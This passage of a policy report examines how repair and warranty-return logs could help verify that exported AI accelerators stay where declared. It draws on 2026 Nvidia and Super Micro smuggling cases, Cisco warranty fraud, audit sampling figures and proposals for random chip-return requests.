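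Of the 74 servers that reached China, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The other 56 never left Taiwan. Prosecutors want five-year sentences for four of the nine defendants, including the Nvidia manager. Nvidia, which is not accused of wrongdoing, said it would work with the authorities to help resolve the allegations. Super Micro said the arrests of two former employees resulted from its cooperation.

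The company and its employees may have very different incentives. At about $500,000 each, the 130 servers would have brought in around $65 million, less than a tenth of a percent of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter. A scandal could have hurt Nvidia much more than the sale would have helped it. But B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million each, so resellers could make about $37 million on 74 of them, enough to pay an insider very well.

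Vendors can also be careless without being corrupt. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia cut its list in July after pressure from Washington, sending inspectors and phoning customers to check that their businesses were genuine. The Next Web puts the cut at more than half the customers. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that in October, US officials had identified gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. Nvidia has called compliance a top priority and enforcement "rigorous and effective". However, Flying Tiger had been on the approved list, so a verifier shouldn't assume that an approved customer is honest.

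Support staff matter as much as sales staff here because they write the repair log. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that, after its internal investigation, Super Micro disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. The company hasn't said that anyone altered a repair record, but someone with access to the RMA system could delete a request from Shanghai or change its address to one in Malaysia.

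Vendors' liability for a resale depends on what they knew, so they may fear that investigating a strange repair request will create evidence against them. A law could protect vendors that report such requests within, say, ten days and penalize those that withhold them. It could also provide payments for whistleblowers, since a junior support engineer may notice an altered address before any auditor does.

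### False returns at Cisco

Some false entries in return logs come from warranty fraud rather than smuggling. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, has lost millions of dollars to people who claimed replacements for parts they didn't have. In 2007 federal prosecutors in California charged a Massachusetts man with using false names and private mailboxes in at least 39 states to cheat Cisco at least 700 times. A federal court in Philadelphia later sentenced Justin David May to seven and a half years in prison for inventing customers and faults to get replacements from Cisco, Microsoft and other companies.

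Advance replacement makes this fraud possible. Accelerators are probably attractive targets, since an H100 costs about as much as a car and fits in a small box.

To a verifier, such a fraud can look like diversion. If a thief in another country quotes the serial number of a module that is running in its declared rack, the vendor's log will show a foreign company asking for service on it. The 95 percent probability that module 3107 had gone abroad was based on a rate of mistaken requests of 1 in 10,000 modules a year. If fraud raised that rate to 1 in 200, the probability would fall to about 30 percent.

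The vendor can filter out most false entries by checking the unit that comes back. Until the unit arrives, the verifier should treat the return request as an unconfirmed lead. When it arrives, staff should photograph the label, read the serial number electronically, and run attestation if the module still starts. If it doesn't start, they would have to compare the board number and component markings with the manufacturing record.

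These checks would also catch a holder who fakes repairs to hide missing chips. If 5,000 of 20,000 declared chips are gone, the holder needs about 22 extra returns a year to reach the expected 90. It could buy broken H100s second-hand and relabel them, but their components would not match the serial numbers on the new labels.

### Checking the vendor's log

An auditor can find careless gaps in a vendor's log with a fairly small sample. If the vendor failed to record 5 percent of its returns, tracing 60 random modules from the warehouse shelves back to the log would reveal at least one omission about 95 percent of the time. An insider protecting a single customer might delete only one entry in a thousand, and the same sample would then find a deletion only 6 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore sample more modules from customers whose chips would be most valuable to smugglers.

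The auditor should also look beyond the company's own paperwork. In 2024 a Super Micro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. Gerut reports that the alleged smuggling was already under way. A sample of 11 is small, but a larger one might not have helped if the documents were forged.

Test requests would help more against insiders. With the regulator's permission, the auditor could send the vendor a support request from a restricted country, quoting the serial number of a module that the vendor sold elsewhere. A month later, the auditor would check whether the request was still in the log and whether anyone had reported it. Support staff wouldn't know which requests were tests, so deleting any request would be risky.

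The auditor should also compare the chipmaker's log with the server builder's, because the same faulty module will often appear in both. If Super Micro logged 480 faulty modules from customers but sent Nvidia 500, the auditor should ask where the other 20 came from. Some differences will be innocent, because builders find faults in their own factories and send modules back in batches. The auditor should match serial numbers over a full year rather than compare monthly totals.

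To hide a return from this comparison, an insider would normally need an accomplice at the other company. The Taiwanese indictment alleges such cooperation between an Nvidia manager and Super Micro staff. People at the two companies can also have personal ties. *Supermicro sued by shareholders* (Morales, 2026) reports that shareholders suing Super Micro claim a former executive, who is married to an outgoing Nvidia vice president, must have known about illicit sales. The claim is unproven, and a marriage is not evidence that anyone changed a record. Still, the auditor should ask both companies to disclose such ties. For the riskiest customers, the auditor should also use a record from outside both companies, such as a courier's or a customs agency's.

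### Random return requests

A verifier can avoid relying on the vendor's log by asking the holder to send in a few chips. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the holder would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or similar post, where staff would check and return them. A late, missing or altered chip would lead to an investigation or an inspection.

An ordinary warranty return also brings a chip to someone who can examine it, but the holder chooses which chips to send. If chips are requested at random, the holder can't know in advance which ones it will have to send.

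The deadline has to be short because chips are easy to move by air. A flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes about six hours, though a smuggler would also need time to find the module, remove it and get it through customs. They might manage that within 48 hours for one module, but 16 modules from 16 different servers would be much harder. Avellar and Grunewald would also require an established carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, whose records should show where it collected the package. That would make it harder to ship a chip from somewhere else.

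Avellar and Grunewald warn that a holder could move the right serial number to a different chip or send a replica. Attestation would catch both, but an SXM module won't run on its own, so the embassy would need a compatible server. Some newer racks make requests even harder, because their GPUs share a board with other processors and the holder would have to send the whole board.

The holder's main cost is downtime. Suppose each request idles an eight-GPU server for a week and GPU time is worth $2 an hour. Sixteen requests would cost about $43,000, plus shipping and insurance. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS lend replacement chips from a reserve, which could avoid most of this cost. The government would also have to pay for secure storage and trained staff at each post, so they suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

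Small thefts are more expensive to find. Sixteen requests would almost certainly reveal that a quarter of a fleet was missing, but if only 1 percent was missing, they would reveal it just 15 percent of the time. Raising that to 95 percent would take about 300 requests and cost the holder around $800,000 in downtime. BIS couldn't do that for every holder, so it should use the repair logs to choose which holders to send the larger batches of requests. A fleet with far fewer returns than similar fleets would be a good candidate, as would one whose serial numbers keep appearing in other companies' support requests.
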